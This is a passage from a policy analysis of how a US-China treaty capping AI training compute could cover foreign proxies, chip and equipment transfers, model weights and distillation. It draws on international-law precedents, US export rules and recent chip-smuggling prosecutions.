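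Taiwan needs separate treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. The website's commentary proposes a similar agreement for AI among Taiwan, the United States and the treaty's inspectors, which could place chip factories under monitoring without deciding whether Taiwan may sign treaties.

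The nuclear arrangement has had one serious test. In the 1980s Taiwan was secretly working towards a nuclear weapon, and an official exposed the work by defecting to the United States with documents in 1988. Washington then made Taiwan close its largest research reactor. Inspections had constrained the project, but American influence over Taiwan ended it. In an AI treaty between the United States and China, that influence would in practice make the United States responsible for Taiwan's compliance, and Beijing would object to any wording that treated Taiwan as a state. The commentary does not work through that problem, though the IAEA has managed a version of it since Beijing took over China's seat in the UN in 1971.

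### Reaching the output instead

The duties so far all try to stop the run. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead regulates the use of the results. Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers and users based outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU. According to Recital 22, in the Act's explanatory introduction, this rule is meant to prevent circumvention. Otherwise, a company in the EU could hire a firm abroad to do a task with an AI system that the Act treats as high-risk. The firm could process data sent lawfully from the EU and return the answer without anyone putting the system on the European market.

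Article 2 applies if the output "is used" in the Union, whereas Recital 22 refers to output intended for use there. If a client forwarded a foreign firm's report to Paris without the firm's knowledge, the firm could fall under the Act on the article's wording but not on the recital's. A and B should choose one test. For a duty on governments, actual use is the better test because B would not have to prove what C's laboratory intended.

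In a treaty, the rule would bind the party that benefits. A would promise not to use, or let its companies use, the output of any model trained above the limit after the treaty took effect. The cut-off date would exempt DeepSeek-R1 and other existing models. The promise doesn't depend on C's cooperation. Like the ban on possession and use in Miotti's draft, it also covers the case that the other duties handle worst, in which C trains the model entirely on its own and sells A's army a subscription.

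The EU can fine a foreign provider that does business in Europe, but it has little power over one with no assets there, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. A treaty between A and B could not include that exclusion, because A's army is the customer that B is worried about. B would also have trouble detecting a breach, because a chatbot's answer does not show how much computation went into training the model, and A's army would be reading it on a classified network. Intelligence might show that A has an account with C's laboratory. It would be much harder to show that a missile design in A's archives began as the output of C's model, and a rule about "output" should specify whether such a design counts.

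## How could it reach developers that act for a state without belonging to it?

Company D could also stay out of the project almost entirely. Suppose some of its engineers resign, move to State C and found a start-up. D buys 40 per cent of the shares, and State A's research ministry gives the start-up a grant, which it spends on chips. A year later the start-up trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither A nor D ran the computation, and C never promised to limit it. B can complain only if something connects the run to A. The Allies faced the same difficulty with the German navy's design office in The Hague.

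General international law has rules for deciding when private conduct counts as a state's, and they apply unless a treaty replaces them. The International Law Commission (2001) set them out in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but the UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001, and international courts often rely on them. Under the articles, private conduct counts as a state's only in a few exceptional cases.

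### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

Under Article 5, a company's conduct counts as the state's when the company is using governmental authority that the law gives it. If a railway company runs its own police force under a statute, the policing is covered but the ticket sales are not. If A's parliament authorised D to inspect other companies' chips, the inspections would be A's acts, but D's training runs would still be its own. The start-up in C has no public powers, and a grant does not give it any.

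Even if A owned the start-up outright, B would still need evidence that A had used its ownership to direct what the start-up did. In 1987 the tribunal that hears claims between Iran and the United States refused to hold Iran responsible for a seizure of property by its state oil company, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to make the company seize the property. The tribunal did hold Iran responsible in other cases, where the government had used its control of a company to get a particular result.

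Article 11 covers conduct that a state "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. It draws on the International Court of Justice's 1980 judgment on the American embassy in Tehran, which Iranian militants had seized in November 1979. The Court did not treat the original attack as Iran's act, but held that the occupation became one once Ayatollah Khomeini announced that it would continue until the United States met his demands, and other authorities complied. A government that uses a proxy has good reason never to claim the work, and general approval does not count as adoption. A could therefore congratulate the start-up, and probably buy a licence to its model, without adopting the run.

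That leaves Article 8, under which private conduct counts as the state's if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. Any one of the three is enough, but it must concern the specific act. If the grant agreement obliges the start-up to train a model of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, A has given an instruction and the run counts as A's. If the agreement funds "research infrastructure", it contains no such instruction, and B has to prove direction or control.

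### The contras and the Bosnian Serb army

The Court set the standard for control in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The United States had armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted the Court to treat the rebels' abuses of civilians as American acts. The Court refused because it found no proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. Even a decisive American part in financing the contras, choosing their targets and planning their overall campaign would not have been enough.

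The CIA had given the contras a manual on guerrilla warfare that recommended, among other things, shooting people who tried to leave a captured town. The Court held that the United States had encouraged unlawful acts by producing the manual, but it did not attribute the acts to the United States.

The Court applied the same test in 2007, in a case brought by Bosnia, to decide whether Serbia was responsible for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. Serbia had supplied the Bosnian Serb army and paid the salaries of some of its officers. The Court held that a state must control each operation in which violations occur for them to count as its own acts, and found that Serbia had not instructed or controlled the massacre.

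In the *Tadić* case in 1999, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test. It required only "overall control" of an organised armed group, meaning that the state finances and equips the group and also helps to plan and supervise its military operations. The tribunal was deciding whether a conflict was international, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected "overall control" as a test for state responsibility. The start-up would probably fall outside this test too, because A has financed and equipped it but A's officials have not helped to plan its work.

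Governments that subsidise AI laboratories will seldom meet the stricter standard. A ministry usually wants a capable model and leaves the size of the training run to the engineers, so no official needs to mention FLOP. State A could choose the research goals, pay for the chips and ask for monthly reports, and State B would still lack proof that A controlled the run that broke the limit. It is reasonable to argue for a strict test, because a looser one would make governments answer for decisions they never saw. But a strict test also makes it easier for a state to exceed the limit through a proxy.

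Article 16, on aid and assistance, makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act. It doesn't apply here because the start-up is not a state. Even if C's government did the training, the run would not be wrongful for C, which made no promise.

Another part of the Nicaragua judgment is more useful to B. The Court held the United States responsible for its own conduct, because arming and training the contras itself violated the duty not to intervene in another country. If the AI treaty forbids A to fund training above the limit anywhere, A breaches the treaty by making the grant. B then has to trace A's money and show what A knew, as under the knowledge tests for a catch-all, but it does not have to prove who controlled the start-up.

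### Duties to prevent

A treaty can also make a government responsible for everyone it has the power to regulate. Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the training ban applies to any entity within a party's jurisdiction. If D trained the model at home, B would not need to know whether A had asked for it.

The start-up is outside A's territory and has C's nationality, so the duty does not clearly cover its run. But A has authority over D as a shareholder, over any engineers who are still A's citizens, and over its own grant. The treaty could therefore require A to stop its companies and citizens from financing, supplying or working on runs abroad that exceed the limit.

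Drafters then have to decide how much A must achieve. If A promises to "ensure" that no such run takes place, the run itself puts A in breach, even if D deceived A's regulators. If A promises only to take reasonable steps, a standard lawyers call due diligence, it keeps its promise by making a proper effort, even if the run still takes place.

A state has been held liable before for failing to use due diligence over a private builder. In 1862 a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship for the Confederacy, the southern side in the American Civil War. The American minister in London sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but it sailed before officials acted. It took on its guns near the Azores and, as the *Alabama*, captured or destroyed more than sixty merchant ships. In 1871 Britain agreed to arbitration under a rule that a neutral state must use due diligence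 to prevent private parties from fitting out such ships. The next year the arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million. They held that the care a government owes increases with the danger, and that Britain could not use the weakness of its own laws as an excuse.

The point about weak laws would apply to many parties to an AI treaty. CSIS found that most American allies have nothing equivalent to the US Entity List of restricted foreign companies. EU member states have no end-user restrictions and must use sanctions powers against particular companies. By the arbitrators' reasoning, such a state could not sign the treaty and then use its lack of power as an excuse for failing to stop a company from supplying a start-up abroad. Drafters could set a deadline for passing the necessary laws.

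In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied due diligence to deep-sea mining. A company may explore the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor must do its utmost to make the company comply. The sponsor is not liable for the company's violations if its own laws and supervision were adequate. The judges held developing states to the same basic duties as rich ones, partly because companies would otherwise set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were lightest. An AI treaty that let poorer parties supervise their developers less strictly would create the same incentive.

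In the start-up's case, due diligence would probably have required A's ministry to ask how many chips the grant would buy, what they would be used to train, and whether anyone would check. Scher and colleagues' proposed methods for locating chips, which include mandatory reporting, power monitoring, inspections on request and whistleblower protection, give some idea of what a diligent government could do at home. If the ministry paid without asking, it has probably failed in this duty. If it asked, received a convincing lie and later audited the accounts, A has likely done its duty, and B has no claim even though the forbidden model exists.

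B may also have to wait too long before it can claim a breach. Under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, so A's negligence would not become a breach until the run passed 10^24 FLOP. Even a successful claim might then bring B little. The Court held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide but awarded Bosnia no money, because Bosnia had not shown that a proper effort by Serbia would have averted the massacre. The treaty should therefore make each preventive step, such as screening grants or registering foreign investments, a separate duty, so that A would be in breach as soon as it skipped one.

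The 1967 Outer Space Treaty goes further than requiring due diligence. Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, whether government agencies or private companies carry them out, so nobody has to show that a state controlled the company. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to allow private companies. They compromised by allowing companies and making governments responsible for them, which is an encouraging precedent for two rivals with different economic systems.

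However, the space treaty does not define "national activities". C would clearly be responsible for a start-up registered and operating in C, but it is debatable whether A would be too. A later convention on damage caused by space objects also makes a state liable if it "procures" a launch. An AI treaty could similarly cover a state that procures a training run. That would include a run that A ordered and paid for, but it might not include one that A's grant merely made possible.

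### The American 50 per cent rule

Another option is to ask who owns the developer. The United States has been trying to introduce an ownership test in its export controls. Until September 2025, restrictions on a company on the Entity List also covered its branches, but not its legally separate foreign subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new firm abroad and keep buying through it until officials discovered and listed it too.

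BIS replaced that approach with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Federal Register, 2025) sets out the rule and BIS's reasons for it. Any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties automatically faces the same restrictions as its owners. BIS said the old approach allowed evasion through new companies and forced officials to keep adding names. It chose 50 per cent to match a long-standing Treasury sanctions rule, so that exporters could use checks they already knew. It also asked for comments on whether the figure should be lower.

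The rule adds listed owners' stakes together. In one of BIS's examples, two listed companies own 35 per cent and 15 per cent of an unlisted company, so the rule covers it. If that company owns half of another, the rule covers the other company too, although the listed companies' combined economic interest in it is only 25 per cent. An exporter is liable for a forbidden sale even if it did not know who owned the buyer. If it knows that a listed party has a stake but not how large the stake is, it must find out or apply for a licence, unless an exception applies.

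If D were on such a list, neither its 40 per cent stake nor its influence would bring the start-up under the rule, because the test depends on ownership rather than control, as the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared board members only as a "red flag", which obliges the exporter to investigate further. But if A's national investment fund were also listed and held another 10 per cent, the start-up would be covered.

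The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule from November 2025 until 9 November 2026, after it had applied for only six weeks. The United States agreed to the suspension in a trade truce, in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Although the agreement was with China, the suspension applied to companies from every country, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

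The rule did not return when the year ran out. The two governments had agreed in September 2026 to extend the truce, and BIS extended the suspension to match, through 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reported that BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule before extending the suspension. BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), so it will come back after 10 January unless BIS acts again.

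Six weeks is too short to show whether the ownership test stops evasion, especially since a temporary licence allowed some sales to affiliates throughout. The suspension does show that a government can give up an anti-circumvention rule in exchange for something unrelated. If the ownership test were in A's treaty with B, A could not drop it alone, although A and B could still agree to drop it.

The Treasury's older rule offers better evidence of how owners respond. In 2018 the United States sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including the energy and metals group En+. In January 2019 it lifted the sanctions on En+ after he cut his stake from about 70 per cent to just under 45. The Treasury also limited his voting rights and required a board with a majority of independent directors. If D's stake were the issue, B would want similar conditions, because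 a shareholder with 40 per cent can dominate a company whose other shares are spread among many owners.

A lower threshold, such as the 25 per cent that many countries use to identify a company's real owners, would cover D's stake, but D could then reduce its stake to 24 per cent. Adding stakes together would prevent D from dividing its holding among friendly companies. However, a treaty has no list of suspect owners, and counting every investor from A would go too far. If D held 40 per cent and A's pension funds bought 10 per cent on the stock market, the start-up would become A's responsibility without anyone planning it. Counting only A's government bodies and its AI developers would be more sensible.

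### Who paid and who gets the model

A funding test would cover the start-up more easily, since A's grant bought its chips. The drafters would have to set a minimum share, perhaps a fifth of the computing cost, and decide whether tax relief, cheap loans and advance orders count as funding. Advance orders, at least, should count, because a large enough order lets a start-up borrow the rest.

A benefit test depends on who receives the model. Almost anyone can benefit from a new AI system in some sense, including D as a shareholder if the start-up prospers. A narrower definition would cover a government or developer that receives the weights or gets access on terms not offered to the public. If the start-up sells the same service to everyone and A's army subscribes at the ordinary price, A does not meet this definition. A ban on using the output would have to deal with that case.

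| Test | The start-up in C | How A and D could avoid the test | Who might fail it innocently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's government and developers own at least 50 per cent | Not covered at 40 per cent | D keeps 49 per cent and gets its influence through contracts | A parent company whose local partner deceived it |
| A's government or companies paid at least a fifth of the computing costs | Covered if the grant was that large | The grant pays salaries and rent, which frees other money for chips | A research funder whose grantee changed its plans |
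| A's government or companies receive the weights or privileged access | Covered only if D or A's army receives them | The start-up keeps the weights until a crisis | A customer who bought early access without knowing the size of the run |

These tests have consequences only if someone trains above the limit, which reduces their effect on ordinary investment. D can hold any share of a foreign start-up that makes smaller models. Honest investors still have to check what the company trains, so they need a contractual right to that information.

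Employing D's former staff would be a poor test of whether a company is D's agent, because engineers change jobs all the time and such a rule would punish them for leaving. Their past employment can still support the inference that the company is D's agent when there is other evidence, for example if they all left in the same month and D kept their posts open.

### "Acting on their behalf"

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit training. Its drafters had to decide when to treat private developers like public ones. Article 3 applies the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors "acting on their behalf". For other private actors, each party must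 address risks in a way that fits the convention's aims, but may choose whether to apply the convention's main obligations or take other measures.

The explanatory report to the convention links the phrase to private parties that authorities direct to act or give delegated responsibilities, for instance under a contract for public services. That test is wider than effective control. If A's tax office hired the start-up to build a fraud detector, the start-up would be acting on the tax office's behalf even if nobody in government supervised its training runs. A's research grant is different because it funds the start-up's own project. B could argue that a grant with agreed goals amounts to delegation, but A would probably win.

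The phrase "on behalf of" would matter more in a treaty between A and B than it does in the convention. Under the convention, a company that isn't acting on a state's behalf is still covered by the softer duty to address risks. If the treaty's only ban applied to states and those acting on their behalf, the start-up would not be covered at all. If A and B borrowed the convention's wording, they would need to leave out its exclusion of national defence, as they would the military exclusion in the EU's AI Act. They would also need to state that "on behalf of" includes work that a party has commissioned, funded or agreed in advance to buy.

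The treaty could also presume that A is responsible for a foreign run over the limit if at least two of ownership, funding and benefit link the run to A. Ownership would count from 25 per cent. D's 40 per cent and A's grant would therefore be enough to trigger the presumption. A could rebut it by showing that it had taken the required preventive steps, using the grant conditions, its audit reports and proof that it stopped paying when it learned of the run. This puts the burden of proof on the government that holds the documents, while letting an honest government clear itself.

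If A had given no grant, D had bought no shares, and neither had received the weights, the presumption would not arise. Former employees of D would then have built a large model in C with local money, and B would have to take that up with C.

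## Which transfers of chips, weights and other components should be covered?

Even a start-up with local money and no link to A has to buy chips, and it would finish sooner if it could start from weights that someone else had trained. A and B can't restrict every input to AI, since those include electricity and mathematics graduates, so they have to choose which ones to cover.

Nuclear treaties concentrate on enriched uranium, which is comparatively easy to control. Inspectors can weigh it to check whether any is missing. A supplier can take it back, as the United States and Russia have done with fuel they sent to foreign research reactors. Highly enriched uranium also has few civilian uses, so a large order attracts attention. Components of AI systems are harder to control. Inspectors can count AI chips, and a government can seize them or cut their power, but a chip that could train a forbidden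 model may instead be used to run a bank's customer service chatbot. Nobody can count the copies of a model's weights or get them all back.

### Chips and the machines that make them

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that tracking new chips would stay workable even if a treaty lowered its limit, because so few firms make advanced chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Existing chips are harder to track. The paper cites a count in which researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

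A run in C could be far smaller than that. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 200 H100s would complete 3 × 10^24 FLOP in about six months. Those chips would fill 25 standard eight-chip servers, which would fit in one room. To stop such a run by controlling chips, A and B would have to act before the chips reach C.

Under Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the rules for a sale depend on the item and the buyer. When D sells AI chips to a buyer in B, the technical body approves the sale unless it finds a reason to object, then tracks the chips until the buyer installs them in a declared facility. The Executive Council must unanimously approve each sale of chip-making equipment between parties, after considering whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. If the buyer is in C, the draft presumes denial for both chips and equipment.

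The drafters treat equipment more strictly than chips because chips last only a few years, so a mistaken sale of chips does limited damage, while a factory can produce new chips for much longer. They especially want to prevent a state from joining the treaty, building a chip industry with other parties' machines, and then withdrawing. They also intend the presumption of denial to reward membership, since only parties could readily buy chips.

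The equipment rule also applies to sales inside one country. An American factory would need China's consent to buy an etching machine from an American supplier, and a Chinese factory would need American consent to buy one from a Chinese supplier. That may suit drafters who want the council to be able to cap total chip production, but it would let each country veto the other's routine replacement of worn-out machines. A presumption of approval for like-for-like replacements would mostly solve this problem. The definition of equipment also omits spare parts and maintenance. Lithography machines need regular servicing by the maker's engineers, so a duty to stop servicing is the closest equivalent to recalling machines that buyers already have.

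Under Article V, owners must treat broken or surplus chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and may not salvage parts without permission. Otherwise, D could write off 200 working chips as scrap and send them to C.

Another paragraph of Article VI goes much further, requiring the technical body to authorise any sale to a non-party of a chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, whether or not the chip is for AI. Manufacturers have used such processes for more than a decade to make chips for phones, laptops and games consoles. The draft doesn't specify whether selling a phone counts as transferring the chip inside it. If it does, C's whole electronics trade would depend on American and Chinese goodwill, so an exemption for finished consumer goods would be sensible.

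### Naming products or measuring performance

A treaty that banned sales of "the H100" to C would allow sales of the H200, which Nvidia released a year later. Defining chips by performance would also cover products that nobody has designed yet. The MIRI draft measures capacity in H100-equivalents, using the same total processing performance (TPP) score as the American export rules. TPP is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 990 × 16 = 15,840. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the score is the same and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different format.

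The draft adds up performance on this measure to decide which clusters a party must declare, but its transfer rules apply to "AI chips", which it defines as circuits designed primarily for AI, plus other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. That is closer to a test of purpose, which makers could dispute. Nvidia designed the RTX 4090 graphics card for video games, yet it scores about 5,300, high enough for the American rule of October 2023 to restrict its sale to China. The annex that the draft leaves for later should set a score above which any chip counts, whatever its maker designed it for. It could also count weaker chips once one buyer's purchases in a year add up to more than the performance of 16 H100s.

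A single score also misses some differences between chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it has more memory and answers users' questions faster. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think the number of operations per second matters most for training. They also note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does. In principle, suppliers could sell chips with slow links to C, which would be good for ordinary services but bad for training. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, which has slowed links, and this suggests that the links would have to be very slow.

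### What smugglers have done

The smuggling that followed the American chip controls of 2022 shows how a treaty's transfer rule could fail. The largest case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the charges brought in March 2026 against a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and signed false papers naming itself as the end user. A shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth was diverted in a few weeks of spring 2025.

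The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and an associate used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and put them on the dummies. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to conspiracy charges that included obstructing justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

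An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have taken the dummies for real machines. Inspectors under an AI treaty should therefore switch on a sample of machines and give them a computation that only the real chips could finish in time. Visits are a poor substitute for the draft's continuous monitoring, because a smuggler who knows the date can prepare.

Taiwanese prosecutors say that another network smuggled 74 servers to China before the coast guard seized 56 more in May 2026. The nine defendants include an Nvidia manager, whom the company defends. Taiwan has had to rely on other local laws in such cases, and the manager is charged with forgery and breach of trust, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. An AI treaty should require each party to make unauthorised transfer a crime in itself, so that its prosecutors don't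 have to rely on other laws too.

The number of American cases is still growing. In October federal agents arrested the owner of a California company accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations since Donald Trump returned to office, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The government has announced no charges against Megaspeed, the Singapore company, which denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a suspect, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

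### How many chips got through

Prosecutions cover only detected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for false or failed cases, and scales the result up for undetected ones. The second multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by the volume each handles. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents respectively up to the end of 2025. Combining the two gives 660,000, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The combined estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China.

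The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch's central guess is a quarter, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, earlier estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. CNAS (2025) drew partly on 132 listings on three Chinese websites. The stock stated in those listings implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch's figure for 2024 is similar but only weakly confirms the CNAS estimate, because Epoch's grey-market model borrows CNAS's assumptions about the number and size of sellers.

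Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of classifying goods in transit, but those reasons are unlikely to explain a gap of more than $3 billion. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* also reports that researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. These patterns don't show where the chips were, since a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia would presumably carry the same ones.

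If the United States and China signed the MIRI draft, most of this trade would lose its purpose, since China could buy chips openly with a presumption of approval. Smugglers would instead profit from moving chips into C. The draft would also require China to register every cluster above the limit within 120 days, including clusters of smuggled chips. Epoch notes that selling such chips is legal inside China, so owners who registered them would not be confessing to a crime at home. They might still keep quiet to protect their suppliers from American prosecutors. If the United States offered an amnesty for chips that owners declare on time, it would give up some convictions, but the register would be much more complete.

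### The licensed sale of H200s

The United States has also tried licensing chip sales to China. In January 2026 it replaced its presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the chips were subject to a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. Because the quantity limit is a ratio, it rises whenever American customers buy more. A and B would need a fixed cap to limit what C could do.

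In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing let in the first deliveries in August, but that most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Nvidia gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

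Financial Express, citing Reuters, says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That would nearly equal Epoch's estimate of all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. But if each chip cost $25,000, roughly the H100 price implied by one case in Epoch's data, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

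The episode shows that a buyer's government can block chips that the seller's government has approved. The MIRI draft builds on this by requiring the sending and receiving parties to work together on the route, custody and receipt of each shipment. But when C is the buyer and wants the chips, only the seller's side checks the shipment.

### Selling and publishing weights

A developer that sells a model's weights still has them, and so does anyone who copied the file. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model on condition that they didn't share them. Within about a week someone had posted the file online, and Meta's requests to take copies down did not stop it from circulating.

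The MIRI draft relies on its post-training limit rather than trying to recall weights. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them already public. Sixteen H100s, the most that an owner may keep without monitoring, would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, so the limit is weaker against a patient offender than it looks.

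Article VI covers only hardware. Nobody can undo a transfer of weights, so a clause on weights should require approval before the transfer. If A and B ban sending the weights of any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP to a state outside the treaty, they should extend the ban to private buyers in that state. They should also define "transfer" to include giving a customer access to a server from which it can download the weights. Under these rules, D could still sell C's laboratory an online service that runs the same model.

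If the treaty exempts publication, as the US AI Diffusion Rule did, D can lawfully give C's laboratory the weights by publishing them. B would get them too, but publication would still serve D's purpose if D mainly wanted to help C past the limit. The sales ban would then stop only the sales that D wanted to keep exclusive. If the treaty counts publication as a transfer, it ends open release above 10^23 FLOP, and the many university researchers who rely on open models could reasonably object. A and B could set a higher threshold for publication than for private sales, because publication gives neither side a secret advantage.

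### Theft and distillation

A ban on transfers does not cover theft, since a developer whose weights are stolen has not transferred them. In the best-documented recent theft of AI secrets, a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, stole documents about the company's AI chips and the software that links them, rather than weights. An American jury convicted him in January 2026. To protect its weights, Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that a theft would take longer and staff would have more time to notice.

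An AI treaty could follow the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which sets minimum security levels for nuclear material in international transport and requires states to tell others concerned about a theft as soon as possible. The treaty could set security standards for weights above a threshold and give a party 24 hours to report a loss. The standards would also help with staged thefts. If A let C's intelligence service steal D's weights, B might never prove the arrangement, but it could show that D's security fell below the standard.

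Distillation transfers no files. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington did this with 1,000 questions and a Google model. They trained an open model from Alibaba on the answers for 26 minutes, using 16 H100s, and it then beat a preview version of OpenAI's o1 model on competition mathematics. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that training took about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about a four-hundredth of their draft's monitoring threshold. Alibaba's model had already learned a great deal of mathematics, however, so the experiment showed how little compute distillation needs to draw out an existing skill, but it showed much less about whether distillation can turn a weak model into a strong one.

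Companies have also accused competitors of distillation on a much larger scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it favours tighter export controls. If they are right, the average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, which is not unusual for a busy programmer. A cap on each customer's use would therefore probably have missed most of the accounts.

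A treaty could forbid parties, and companies under their jurisdiction, from selling access that they know the buyer will use to train a model above the limit. It could also require providers to verify large customers and investigate groups of accounts that behave alike. A broader rule, such as a ban on selling AI services to C, would cut off millions of ordinary users to stop a few laboratories. Distillation also matters less under a FLOP limit than it may seem, because the treaty would not prevent C's laboratory from training a model under 10^24 FLOP, whether or not the laboratory used D's answers to improve it.

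Training code and methods spread through papers and people who change jobs. Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers them by banning assistance with prohibited research, including funding, hosting, teaching and publishing. Ordinary training data, such as web pages and books, has so many other uses that restricting its export would achieve little.

### Nuclear parts and resale contracts

Article III(2) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets a safeguards condition on exports of nuclear material and of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it. The treaty doesn't list the items. A group of supplier states, the Zangger Committee, published a list in 1974 that included complete reactors and special pumps, and it has updated the list without amending the treaty.

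The phrase leaves out goods with other uses. In 1978 a British factory sold Pakistan inverters, devices that control the speed of electric motors, for its uranium centrifuges. Britain's export list didn't mention inverters, and the government restricted them only after a member of parliament raised the matter. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built much of its secret nuclear programme with ordinary industrial goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a larger body of exporting states, responded in 1992 with a second list for goods with both nuclear and other uses.

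For AI, "especially designed" would work best for chip-making equipment. A machine that stacks high-bandwidth memory has few other purposes, and its makers know who their customers are. The phrase would work badly for chips, because nobody designs a chip especially for training above 10^24 FLOP, and a list of chips designed for AI in general would cover the chips in hospital servers. The performance score is better for chips. A and B could usefully borrow the article's safeguards condition for chips as well. The MIRI draft cites the article as a precedent but sets a presumption of denial instead.

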